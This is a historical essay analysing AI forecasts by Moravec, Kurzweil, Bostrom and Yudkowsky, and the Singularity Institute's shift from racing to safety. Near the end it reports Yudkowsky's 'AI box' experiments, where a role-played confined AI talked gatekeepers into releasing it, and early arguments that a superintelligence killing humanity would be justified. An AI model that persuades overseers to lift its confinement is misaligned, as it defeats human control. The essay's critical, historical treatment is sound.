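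The increase in Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power explains little of the delay, however. A hundredfold increase is less than seven doublings, and Moravec found that faster growth in computer power had partly made up for the last tenfold rise. The assumed price of the machine explains far more. In the 1970s he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, costing a few billion dollars. Nobody offered the money, so he based his next date on a supercomputer of the kind weapons laboratories used, and when that seemed unlikely too, on a computer that one researcher could afford. Reducing the price from a few billion dollars to $10,000 takes about 18 doublings of computer power per dollar. At two years each, the rate Moravec gave for the decades up to 1980, that is 36 years, nearly all of the difference between 1988 and 2028.

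Moravec's date of 1988 depended on a crash programme that never happened, so nobody tested it. He was wrong about what people would pay for, which is a different mistake from being wrong about the brain, but anyone who took the ten years as a forecast would still have been misled.

Readers disagree about the date Moravec gave for human-level AI in *Mind Children* (1988). The Timelines wiki lists it as 2010, and Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) has an imaginary Moravec predict strong AI in "2010 or thereabouts". Commenters on the essay objected that this misreads the book. Moravec had written that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. The publisher's summary of the book puts human equivalence "within forty years", which means by 2028. The commenters have the stronger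 case, because Moravec gave 2010 only for the most expensive hardware and had already stopped expecting anyone to spend that much on AI.

Even 2028 may have been a date for affordable hardware more than for human-level intelligence. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted the book's opening prediction that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, by 2038. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) expected machines to reach the human level by 2040 and surpass us by 2050. The second book therefore looks twelve years more cautious when 2040 is compared with 2028, but only two years more cautious when it is compared with 2038.

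Moravec's 1998 article gives an earlier date than either because it is about hardware. He expected machines with the computing power of a human brain to be cheap in the 2020s, and home computers to have that power before 2030. In *Robot* he allowed time for four generations of robots, each lasting about ten years, with abilities like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. He based this schedule on when he expected computers to match the power of each animal's brain, so his allowance for software was also a hardware calculation.

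Moravec's early stages soon fell behind schedule. In *Rise of the Robots*, his 1999 *Scientific American* article, he predicted that by 2010 there would be human-sized mobile robots that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. No household robot did all that in 2010. In a later talk, *Robots*, he moved the date for machines capable of most simple chores to 2020 and the date for the second, mammal-like stage to 2030, and he expected robots to be able to do every human task by mid-century. He had admitted in the preface to his book that his timescale was "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

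### Kurzweil keeps 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil, by contrast, has kept his dates. In 1999 he first predicted human-level AI for 2029, according to TWiT, a technology podcast network. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) repeated that date and, according to PC Gamer's summary, predicted that human brains would merge with AI in 2045.

Kurzweil also argues from computer speed. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a *Popular Mechanics* article, wrote that Kurzweil expected human-level AI once computers could perform a trillion operations a second. That can't be right, because the fastest computer had already passed that speed by 1997. In his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 2 × 10^16 operations a second, which is between Moravec's estimate and Bostrom's high estimate.

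Kurzweil relied on a longer record of computer growth than Moore's law. He told Science Friday in 2024 that computing had followed an "absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" for 81 years, through relays, single transistors and integrated circuits. A straight line on such a graph means a constant doubling time. In his earlier books he had expected the doubling to speed up, which would make the line curve upwards. So he dropped part of his theory but kept the date that went with it.

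In the same interview, about his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he kept both years, though he thought AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029. (A machine passes this test if judges who exchange messages with it can't tell it from a person.) He repeated the 2045 date at MIT in October 2025, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025). In September 2026, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported that he still held to his forecast of about 2029. "I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029", he said in a podcast interview quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*.

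The event Kurzweil predicts for 2029 seems to have changed, however. According to the summary of another talk in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, he defines human-level AI as expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine ideas from them. He now considers the Turing test too easy because it only requires a machine to match an ordinary person. Raising the standard in this way can rescue a date, although people usually accuse forecasters of lowering it. If machines passed the Turing test in 2025, a forecast of 2029 for the test would be too late, but a forecast of 2029 for expertise in thousands of fields would still be open.

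Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 also varies. At MIT he spoke of human intelligence expanding a millionfold, but the Lifeboat summary gives a thousandfold. If intelligence grew in step with computing power from 2029, a thousandfold increase would take ten doublings, or one every 19 months. A millionfold increase would take twenty, or one about every ten months. The thousandfold increase is in line with Moore's law, but the millionfold increase would require computing power to grow nearly twice as fast.

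In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) reprinted his sceptical review of Kurzweil's 2005 book and introduced it with the joke that superhuman AI, "like fusion power", is always twenty years away. The joke doesn't fit Kurzweil, because his date for human-level AI was thirty years away when he gave it and is now about three.

Kurzweil defends his dates by pointing to his record. He told TWiT that he had made 147 predictions and that 86% had proved accurate. A supporter broke this score down into 115 correct predictions and 12 "essentially correct" ones, meaning they came true a year or two late. An outside reader graded the Wikipedia list that the supporter had cited and found only 7% of the predictions accurate.

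Strictness about a year or two can't explain such a wide gap, because Kurzweil would still score 78% without the 12 late predictions. The two markers must have interpreted the predictions differently, and many are vague enough to allow that. Where a prediction is clear, the generous reading is harder to defend. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Life expectancy in the United States was then rising by about a fifth of a year annually, and nothing like his prediction had happened by 2011.

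Neither score is much evidence for or against the 2029 date, because most of the 147 predictions concern particular products and uses of computers. Someone could predict those well and be wrong about human-level AI, or the reverse.

### Where the arithmetic held and where it failed

Bostrom's hardware forecasts were good. Supercomputers passed 10^14 operations a second by 2005, within his window for the low estimate. They passed 10^17 in June 2018, when Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached 1.2 × 10^17 on the standard benchmark in the TOP500 ranking. That was within his window of 2015 to 2024, even though he trusted Moore's law only until 2012. Over the whole period, supercomputer speed doubled about every 15 months on average, halfway between the two doubling times he assumed.

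Software did not advance on the schedule Bostrom expected. He had guessed that the basic principles of the brain would be understood by 2012, and by then nobody had a human-level machine that lacked only its program. AlexNet, an image-recognition program that helped to start the present boom in neural networks, did appear that year. But its designers trained it with backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections according to the errors in its output. Bostrom had written that backpropagation "doesn't scale well" beyond networks of a few thousand neurons. He wanted learning rules closer to the brain's, but most of the progress since 2012 has come from backpropagation.

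The calculation also left out most of the computation needed for learning. Bostrom and Moravec estimated the speed needed to run a finished mind, but a neural network has to be trained before it can do anything useful. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Running continuously at full speed, the record-holding computer of October 2005 would have needed twelve years to do this, and Summit less than ten days. This helps to explain why so little happened when computers passed the low estimate, since they were fast enough to run a mind but still far too slow to train one.

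Moravec partly recognized this in 1998, when he suggested that factories might train robots on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers. A thousand times his figure of 10^14 is 10^17, which would have moved the important date from 2005 to about 2018, but he didn't make a new forecast based on this.

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a much more elaborate version of the method, called Bio Anchors, which did count the computation needed for training. She combined five guesses about how much it would take to train a human-level AI, several of them based on the brain or on evolution, and arrived at a date in the 2050s. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten judged that she had been close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would become cheaper. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the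 real figure was about 200%. With corrected numbers, a later version of the model gives 2030.

So Bostrom allowed too little time for software and Cotra allowed too much, but both were nearly right about the hardware. Yudkowsky is harsher in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. Machines use both electricity and computation differently from brains, so he sees no reason to predict the date of human-level AI from when machines match the brain on either.

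The comparison with electricity is clever but goes too far. Moravec's examples showed that faster computers helped researchers improve their programs, whereas more electricity would not have made a 1997 computer better at recognising speech. The date when computers would match the brain's speed was a poor guide to when machines would think, but the growth of computing power was a good reason to expect AI to start improving after decades of disappointment.

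## Eliezer Yudkowsky's dates, 1996 to 2001: why they moved earlier

Yudkowsky moved his date for the Singularity from 2025 or later to 2008. He began with the same arithmetic as Moravec and Bostrom, but by 2000 he was also working backwards from when he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world, perhaps around 2010, because he wanted AI to arrive first.

### The essay and the sequence of dates

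In *Sites*, Yudkowsky announced the essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians on 18 November 1996. He gave no date for the Singularity, but he offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get there as fast as possible.

He kept revising the essay. In *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, the version of 27 May, Yudkowsky (2001) asked what happens if computing speed doubles every two years and AIs take over the research. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied his answer into a blog post. The first doubling after AIs reach the human level takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

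2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

after which, on paper, the speed is infinite. Yudkowsky wrote that the numbers for computers and the brain "match in: 2021", and that he would like to do it sooner.

Papworth compared this to the joke that Elvis impersonators, at their current rate of growth, would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. The joke is a fair warning about extrapolation. The argument also depends on research speeding up in step with thinking, but Max More had objected in 1998 that a faster mind would still have to wait for its experiments.

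The passage doesn't give the numbers behind 2021, but they are easy to guess. On the slower of Bostrom's two schedules, computers would at the end of 2021 reach 10^17 operations a second, the figure Yudkowsky also used. Adding four years puts the Singularity in 2025, the year Jim Fehlinger remembered. The match may be a coincidence, because Yudkowsky mentioned 2025 as his old date for reaching 10^17.

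Fehlinger's other date, 2035, is harder to trace. The critical essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes a 1999 text in which Yudkowsky recalled a graph of the smallest things people could manipulate. The curve reached the size of atoms around 2035. That was a date for nanotechnology, and Fehlinger, who was unsure of his memory, may have confused it with a date for superintelligence.

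The dates that can be traced are these.

| Stated in | Date | Of what | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 2001 | 2025 | hardware equal to a human brain | forecast |
| by 2005, probably in 2001 or earlier | 2021 | hardware equal to a human brain | forecast |
| March 1999 | 2020, or 2006 at best | seed AI becoming superhuman | forecast |
| March 1999 | before 2015, 2003 at the earliest | war with nanotechnology | forecast |
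| October 1999 | 8 January 2008 | the Singularity | hope |
| January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | completed seed AI project | target |
| January 2001 | 2008, range to 2020 | the Singularity | interval |
| 2001 | 2005–2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | the institute's AI becoming superhuman | interval |

The date from October 1999 is easy to misuse. In *>H: The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) posted what he called his "hoped-for timeline". In it, nothing much happens until 2007. On 8 January 2008, the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, starts a seed AI on all the spare computing power on the planet. The AI begins to rewrite itself at nine in the morning, Eastern time, and the Singularity has occurred by two in the afternoon. He may have chosen the year simply to fit the thread's title, since a hundred months from October 1999 run out in February 2008.

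In both March 1999 and January 2000, Yudkowsky expected AI in 2020. The only change in 2000 was a new target. The larger change came in 2001, when he and the institute were treating the target as a forecast and giving 2008 or 2010 as the probable date.

### The race with nanotechnology

Yudkowsky used "nanotechnology" to mean machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler had popularized the idea in the 1980s. In January 1999 Yudkowsky told a fellow list member that, although he was only 19, he would not ask for more time "because Zyvex won't wait". Zyvex was a company trying to develop such machines.

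His evidence was several laboratory successes. Researchers at IBM had spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms, and others had made chemical bonds by pushing atoms together. Laboratories could also produce any DNA sequence and turn it into a protein. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes a text in which he wrote that 100 kilobytes of information from the future could specify a protein that would lead to nanotechnology overnight. He believed Drexler's estimate at the time was 2013, and his own guess was "no later than 2010".

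But nobody had the 100 kilobytes. Being able to make any protein is far from knowing which one to make, just as having a computer as fast as a brain is far from having the program. Bostrom had at least made a separate guess for the missing knowledge, but Yudkowsky seems to have counted each advance in the tools as progress towards the finished machine.

In March 1999 Yudkowsky compared his dates for AI and nanotechnology. His most realistic date for a superhuman seed AI was 2020, but he expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. His most optimistic date for the AI was 2006, and his earliest for the war was 2003. The war would therefore come first by at least five years on the realistic dates and by three on the earliest ones. AI could come first only if it arrived early and the war came late. He gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of survival, which is roughly consistent with those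 dates.

A list member who called himself den Otter replied that people should leave for Mars and delay the Singularity until they could become superhuman themselves. Yudkowsky had already estimated that a human could become the first "Power", meaning a vastly superhuman mind, in 2025 at the earliest and most realistically in 2040. Becoming a Power would require far more advanced nanotechnology than one man would need to destroy the world. Later that day Yudkowsky added that if only one human could ever become a Power, everybody would sabotage everybody else. He concluded that people should create an AI Power as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile.

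Another member, Lyle Burkhead, wrote that the discussion looked as out of touch with reality as Scientology. Yudkowsky agreed about Mars but defended his own view. He said there was obviously at least a 1% chance of the Earth being destroyed, and asked why it should not be 10%, 70% or 95%, since no "protective field" guards us against our own mistakes. This answers anyone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible, but it gives no reason to prefer 70% to 1%, and the case for hurrying depended on the high figure.

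The argument for racing works only if nanotechnology is much deadlier than AI. That October, Xiaoguang Li objected that there was a more than 99% probability that a Power would care nothing for us. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know, but put humanity's chance of surviving a Singularity between 10% and 60%. If nanotechnology would kill practically everyone, even 10% is an improvement and hurrying makes sense. But if people had a 50% chance of surviving the arrival of nanotechnology, a figure invented here for illustration, then rushing to AI would be a terrible mistake at the low end of Yudkowsky's range. He thought waiting wouldn't help, because both technologies would keep getting easier until a single person could develop either one.

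Yudkowsky never worked out the war in any detail. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he admitted that he had trouble picturing the "descent into chaos" and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long each would take. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that made a nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He treated this as a reason to expect the end of the world in about ten years, though it only justified worry.

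### How he arrived at 2010

Yudkowsky called his method navigation. A futurist tries to predict the most likely future, whereas a navigator asks how much an action would change the chances of different futures. In his example, one action leads to a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of the Singularity, and another leads to 20% and 45%. If the war is bad enough, the second action might be better even though it makes the Singularity less likely. He said he had never done this arithmetic and that rough magnitudes were enough.

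To find the deadlines he used "Current Rate No Singularity" time, or CRNS. The CRNS date of a technology is the year in which it would arrive if progress continued at its present pace, nobody made a special effort, and none of the other technologies on the list came first. He gave these dates in January 2000:

| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| adults with brains re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
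| AI | 2020 |
| devices that join a mind to a computer and make it more intelligent | 2020 |
| people whose brains were improved in childhood begin to contribute | 2030 |
| uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) | 2040 |
| uploading everywhere | 2060 |

Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive ten years after nanotechnology, so he thought somebody had to bring it forward by at least ten years. He based the 2010 target entirely on this reasoning, which set a deadline for the project but didn't establish whether anyone could meet it.

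Yudkowsky thought AI could close the gap because it was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. He dismissed uploading because its gap was much larger and its technologies were harder to speed up. The size of the gap is the weaker reason, because both goals required the same fourfold acceleration. Uploading by 2010 meant doing forty years' work in ten, and AI by 2005, the date he preferred, meant doing twenty years' work in five. His case therefore depended almost entirely on how much money could speed up AI, and he gave no figures for that. He also acknowledged that he had not explained where his CRNS dates came from.

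His probabilities for nanotechnology help explain why he preferred 2005. He started from a 1995 *Wired* article that quoted Drexler as predicting nanotechnology for 2015. After adjusting for later news, he gave a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and even odds by 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of further breakthroughs and announcements of large investments.

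If he split the remaining 35% evenly between the years before 2007 and the years after 2015, and then moved the whole curve two years earlier, nanotechnology would have a 17.5% chance of arriving before 2005 and a 50% chance of arriving before 2010. A project that met its 2010 target would lose the race half the time, and one that finished in 2005 would lose about one time in six. Elsewhere in the *Plan* he wrote that the deadline was increasingly looking like 2005, and called that "damned tenuous".

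He also made plans in case nanotechnology came before AI. He wanted survival stations in space, and a crude seed AI that people would design in advance and run as soon as nanotechnology gave them fast enough computers. In case of nuclear war, an "Australian Backup Initiative" would preserve the research for whoever rebuilt civilisation. These plans suggest that he did not think AI by 2010 was the most likely outcome.

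Yudkowsky's preferred date depended on money that nobody had offered. His best guess was that about $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would keep it going for three years. The money would pay for one programmer to write a new programming language called Flare and for Yudkowsky to work on the AI. He didn't expect two programmers to reach the Singularity, but he hoped their early results would attract an industry. In another message from around this time, he wrote that he would have a reasonable chance of reaching it by 2005 if someone gave him $100 million a year, which is about a thousand times the yearly cost of the two-person project.

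The schedule also assumed extraordinary brilliance, a need that Yudkowsky said "can't be helped". He tried not to rely on heroic working hours, which he considered bad planning. He believed he already had enough ideas to complete the plan, but added that he was sure he would "look back on that in five years and laugh".

His reading of the history of AI encouraged him. He thought only one earlier program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, had even attempted to be a true artificial mind, and that it had done pretty well, so there was "no long history of failure to contend with". But many people since the 1950s had expected general intelligence soon and been disappointed. By deciding that their programs had never been real attempts, he conveniently excluded the strongest evidence against a ten-year schedule.

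### Four reasons for 2008

When Fehlinger asked in January 2001 why the new date was 2008, Yudkowsky gave four reasons. The most important, he said, was that he had stopped imagining that the whole human race would link its computers to build the seed AI, because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a group of ordinary computers wired together to work as one.

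This was a big change from the *Plan* of a year earlier, which had called for a whole industry. In a notice he later added to the *Plan*, Yudkowsky credited a better understanding of seed AI and kept the old strategy as a fallback. But he had no working program, or even part of one, to show that the new understanding was correct, so the change was mainly in his opinion of his own design.

His second reason was about hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can perform only about a hundred steps in a row in half a second. Yudkowsky argued that it compensates by using huge numbers of neurons at once to do in a single step what a computer could do with less computing power in a series of quick steps. He pointed out that even a spreadsheet would need massive parallel power if it had to run on a 200-hertz processor. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power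 needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

The argument is plausible for arithmetic or step-by-step reasoning, but much less so for vision, where the brain has a million points to examine at once. Still, the result was not unreasonable, because it lowers the figure from 10^17 to between 10^13 and 10^14 operations a second, and Moravec's figure was 10^14.

Yudkowsky didn't publish a calculation leading from the smaller figure to 2008. As an illustration that is not his own, a factor of 1,000 is 10 doublings and a factor of 10,000 is 13.3. At 18 months each, that takes 15 to 20 years off his old date of 2025:

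2025 − 15 = 2010, and 2025 − 20 = 2005.

So the second reason could account for the entire shift, but only if hardware was the sole obstacle. The two-year doubling from his essay moves the date 20 to 27 years earlier, to between 1998 and 2005. By that calculation, some of the necessary computers already existed when he wrote, and the date depended almost entirely on the software. He had little basis for estimating when the software would be ready except his confidence in his own design.

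The third reason was that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, as had cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of Singularity ideas to a lesser extent. Progress in cognitive science or commercial AI is a reason to expect AI sooner, whereas progress in nanotechnology is mostly a reason to want it sooner, although it might also have produced faster computers. Yudkowsky listed them together, which may partly explain why his deadline for building AI came to look like a prediction of when it would arrive.

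The fourth reason was that Yudkowsky had changed the question. He used to ask how ludicrous it was to think that he would ever collect a cent of Social Security, the American state pension. Now he asked when he had to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. The first question depends on the late end of the range of dates, because the Singularity has to come before he retires, while the second depends on the early end, because he has to act before the Singularity comes. Someone who believed in a range of 2005 to 2020 throughout could answer the first question with 2020 and the second with 2005 without changing his mind.

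So Fehlinger's sequence exaggerates how far Yudkowsky's beliefs had moved, but they had moved. Yudkowsky told Fehlinger that 2025 now seemed "so ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" that he could rely on it, and a change in the question doesn't explain that.

### Samantha Atkins asks for the evidence

Samantha Atkins asked Yudkowsky where he had written up the claim about the Beowulf network, and where the plans for development, funding and staffing were. She also asked, "Where is the beef?" For the hardware argument, she wanted a write-up, evidence and preferably some peer review.

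Yudkowsky answered that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it. This was a small retreat, because the day before he had written that he had "figured out" how. He told her that the steps remaining before work could start would take time. As proof of progress, he told her to compare the first version of his technical manifesto, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, with the second. He said he was visibly closer to the "first line of code" than he had been a couple of years before.

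On peer review, he told her to write up the argument herself if she liked it. He wasn't making a career out of it, and he hadn't made one out of the estimate of 10^17 operations a second in 2025 either. He felt responsible only for choosing the argument that seemed best and making his best guess from it.

That standard is reasonable for a private guess, since people have to plan with whatever arguments they have, but it is a poor one for a public claim on which Yudkowsky hoped to raise money. Atkins could have checked the hardware argument, at least roughly, from what he had posted, but she had no way to check his claim that he knew how to build the AI, which he had put first.

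Other members thought nobody should name dates. In October 2000 one of them wrote, in a thread about Yudkowsky, that an intelligence explosion might happen by 2020, in 2520 or tomorrow, and that it was foolish to say it would happen before a given time. Taken literally, this would make planning impossible, but the writer was right that the latest plausible date was the hard one to set. An unprecedented project can take decades longer than its designers expect for many reasons, but very few would make it finish decades early.

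### How he made the range of 2005 to 2020

In its 2001 statement, the institute described the range of 2005 to 2020 as a guess that depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess was about 2008 to 2015. He had widened the range until the Singularity no longer seemed very likely to come before or after it.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described the problem with this method in 1974. People who start from a best guess and adjust outward usually stop too soon, so their ranges are too narrow. Yudkowsky's extra five years had to cover every way he might be wrong about the design, the hardware, the money and the engineers, but they would have been barely enough for one serious mistake.

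Yudkowsky didn't attach a probability to the range, so it is hard to say exactly how badly calibrated he was. His remark that Fehlinger could rely on 2025 suggests that he was very confident, which makes the miss more damaging. Critics can make his record look worse than it is. Kevin Kelly's chart of predictions, for instance, lists him at 2005, only the early end of his range.

Nanotechnology is a better test because Yudkowsky gave numbers for it. He wrote in the *Plan* that people should express beliefs "in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties", and his 95% range for nanotechnology ended in 2020. If he divided the other 5% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave it a one-in-forty chance of arriving after 2020. It had not arrived by the end of that year. One such miss could be bad luck, but his range for AI also ended in 2020 and also proved too early. The two misses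 are not independent, since he expected each technology to speed up the other, but they are in the same direction, and overconfidence is a much simpler explanation than bad luck.

### Which of the dates have passed

All the dates on which Yudkowsky based his plans have passed. Nobody built a superhuman seed AI by his preferred date of 2005, his target of 2010 or the end of his range in 2020. Nobody has built Drexler's kind of nanotechnology either, which he had expected by 2010. There was therefore no nanotechnological war before 2015, and his claim that such a war would follow the invention remains untested.

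The project missed its 2010 target by a wide margin, though 2010 turned out not to have been a real deadline.

Every time Yudkowsky revised his forecast in these years, he made it less accurate. He had once expected computers to reach 10^17 operations a second in 2025. Summit passed that speed in 2018, so his hardware forecast was too cautious. As a date for the Singularity, 2025 was too early, but it was closer than 2008.

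Yudkowsky has since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. His CRNS dates for re-engineered adults and for devices that make their users more intelligent have also passed without either appearing. His 2030 date for people whose brains were improved in childhood has not yet passed, but those people would have to be growing up now. His date for uploading is 2040.

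## How the Singularity Institute turned from speed to safety

When Yudkowsky set his early dates, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. Within a few years he came to believe that hurrying could kill everyone. The Singularity Institute followed him, slowly and indirectly, and shifted from trying to build an AI to working out how anyone could build one safely.

Emails, news items, bulletins and tax forms record what Yudkowsky and the institute said in public. The main source for his private beliefs is a series of autobiographical posts that he began in September 2008 with *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In them he gives his younger selves names such as "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001", and criticizes them all harshly. He wrote largely from memory, and said in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that he did not trust his own reconstruction and found his old writings too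 painful to read. The posts are therefore least reliable on exact dates and beliefs, and the documents contradict them in a few places.

### Why he expected a superintelligence to be good

By his 2008 account, Yudkowsky came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and knew at once that he would spend his life creating one. When somebody later asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question for the kind of thing people say to belittle intelligence. He reasoned that he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, and that nobody can explain a puzzle about cooperation to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence would imply "supermorality", as he put it in *My Childhood Death Spiral*.

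By 1997, he recalled, he had a more elaborate argument. Let p be the probability that life has meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so

value of building = p × (value of building if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0.

If life is meaningless, building a superintelligence and not building one both have zero value, so people can ignore that case. They have argued about the meaning of life for thousands of years without settling it, so they should build a machine clever enough to find the answer. If the machine then wiped them out, that must have been the right thing to do.

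Yudkowsky's argument can ignore the possibility that life is meaningless, as long as every outcome would be equally good in that case. His worse mistake was to assume, without noticing, that any mind that worked out what was right would have to do it. He knew the standard objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from pure logic, only from another "ought". He replied that by the same reasoning every cause needs an earlier cause, so nothing could exist. He treated morality, like consciousness and existence, as a problem for the superintelligence to solve. That view probably helps to explain why he barred ethics from his Singularitarian list in 1999.

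In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky recalled that all his early strategies assumed progress towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger". But in an October 1999 email he had put humanity's chance of surviving a Singularity at between 10% and 60%. McCullagh (2001), in the *Wired* article *Making HAL Your Pal*, quoted an essay in which Yudkowsky wondered whether a Singularity would take people apart for spare atoms, and wrote: "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." The 1997 argument resolves most of the contradiction, because he knew that a superintelligence might kill everybody but thought it would have a good reason if it did.

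### The nanotechnology debate of 1997 or 1998

Yudkowsky first realised in an argument about nanotechnology, which he placed in 1997 or 1998, that humanity could die out. Other technology enthusiasts said that defence against nanotechnological weapons would be easy, and some imagined unbreakable walls of a diamond-like material. He objected that diamond does not stop a nuclear bomb and that attackers had had the advantage since 1945. He added that people could not even secure computer networks, where they control every one and zero. By the end of the debate he had talked himself into noticing that all intelligent life on Earth was at risk, when he had previously thought that only individual lives were.

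Yudkowsky realised that he had missed something obvious, and guessed that he had missed it because he was too attached to the benefits he expected from the technology. But he did not re-examine the conclusions he had reached in that state of mind. In *Raised in Technophilia* he wrote that he decided to go "full steam ahead on AI" to develop it before nanotechnology. This was what he had been planning to do anyway, "but now, with a different reason."

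The documents support this damaging admission. He was already calling for speed in November 1996, and by March 1999 he was giving nanotechnology as the reason. So he wanted to hurry before he found his main argument for it, which included the comparison of dates that produced his 2010 target.

An argument can be sound even if its author already wanted the conclusion. But Yudkowsky had just learned that one of his favourite technologies could kill everyone, and he should have asked whether the other could too. His admission also gives a reason to distrust the dates he used to justify the race.

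Yudkowsky blamed his upbringing for part of this. He had grown up on books in which scientists raised the standard of living while frightened people opposed vaccines and steam engines. Anyone who said that technology had risks as well as benefits sounded to him like one of those frightened people, and slowing down would have felt like joining them. He kept designing instead, and *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) announced a half-finished design document with the alternative title "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps".

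### An institute to build superintelligence

The institute was founded on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines, or on 22 July, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute. That September Natasha Vita-More, a well-known transhumanist, asked whether it meant to research the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky answered: "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that they had refined their analysis until they knew this course was much more promising than any other, and that time was valuable.

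On its tax returns for 2000 to 2006, the Singularity Institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". But charities file a return after the year it covers, and the institute received tax-exempt status only in April 2001, so it may have added the word "Friendly" after it was founded.

That same September, Yudkowsky marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete. The institute now planned to have a private team build the seed AI instead of developing it as open-source software. In 2008 he recalled that giving up the open-source project was the one real change he made after he began to take the danger of AI seriously. At the time, however, he attributed the changes largely to his better understanding of seed AI and did not mention danger.

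### Friendly AI as a contingency plan

According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Friendly AI began in 2000 with a small objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky to his own proof. He had left out the possibility that life is meaningless because he thought nothing would matter in that case. But even then, some people might prefer that an AI not kill them, so something would still matter to them.

By his own logic, Yudkowsky could have ignored people's wishes, since in a meaningless universe it would not be right to respect them. But those people would then have a motive to oppose his project and support one that did respect their wishes, and he found the thought of people fighting over the Singularity unbearable. He also thought that Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, would probably rather not die even if the universe was meaningless, and he did not want to take Atkins's money under false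 pretences. So he began to work out how programmers could write a fallback morality into an AI, in case it found no morality of its own.

McCullagh's article supports this date. He reported in April 2001 that Yudkowsky had spent the previous eight months on his treatise about friendliness, which puts its start around August 2000.

Having Friendly AI as a fallback made it easier for Yudkowsky to admit that he might be wrong. While his plan depended on a superintelligence discovering the right goals for itself, doubting that it would do so meant giving up hope for the Singularity. With the fallback, he could allow a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and later 20%, and still have a plan. Calling Friendly AI a contingency plan also let him avoid saying outright that he had made a mistake.

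In 2008 Yudkowsky thought this had been a bad way to change his mind. Each concession was small enough for him to patch the old argument and carry on, and no single problem was bad enough to make him start over. This is a fair criticism of his strategy, but the gradual approach had one benefit. Yudkowsky says what mattered was that he had begun spending time on the details of AI morality, whatever his reasons, and he might not have started if he had had to give up everything else first.

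Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* on 15 June 2001. He used "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit people and do not harm them, once they can make plans in the real world. He refused to rely on an AI staying fairly stupid or believing something false, because such safeguards would fail as it improved. He also assumed that nobody could confine it by force. In 2002 he tested a version of this assumption in two "AI box" experiments, playing a confined AI while a volunteer acted as gatekeeper. Timelines records that both gatekeepers let him out. Two volunteers are a small sample, though a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

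He wanted an AI that would behave well even if its programmers had described good behaviour wrongly. He imagined a planet where two factions fight over which side of the road to drive on, each believing that its side would lead to fewer accidents. An AI in charge of traffic should therefore aim to reduce accidents and find out for itself which side is safer.

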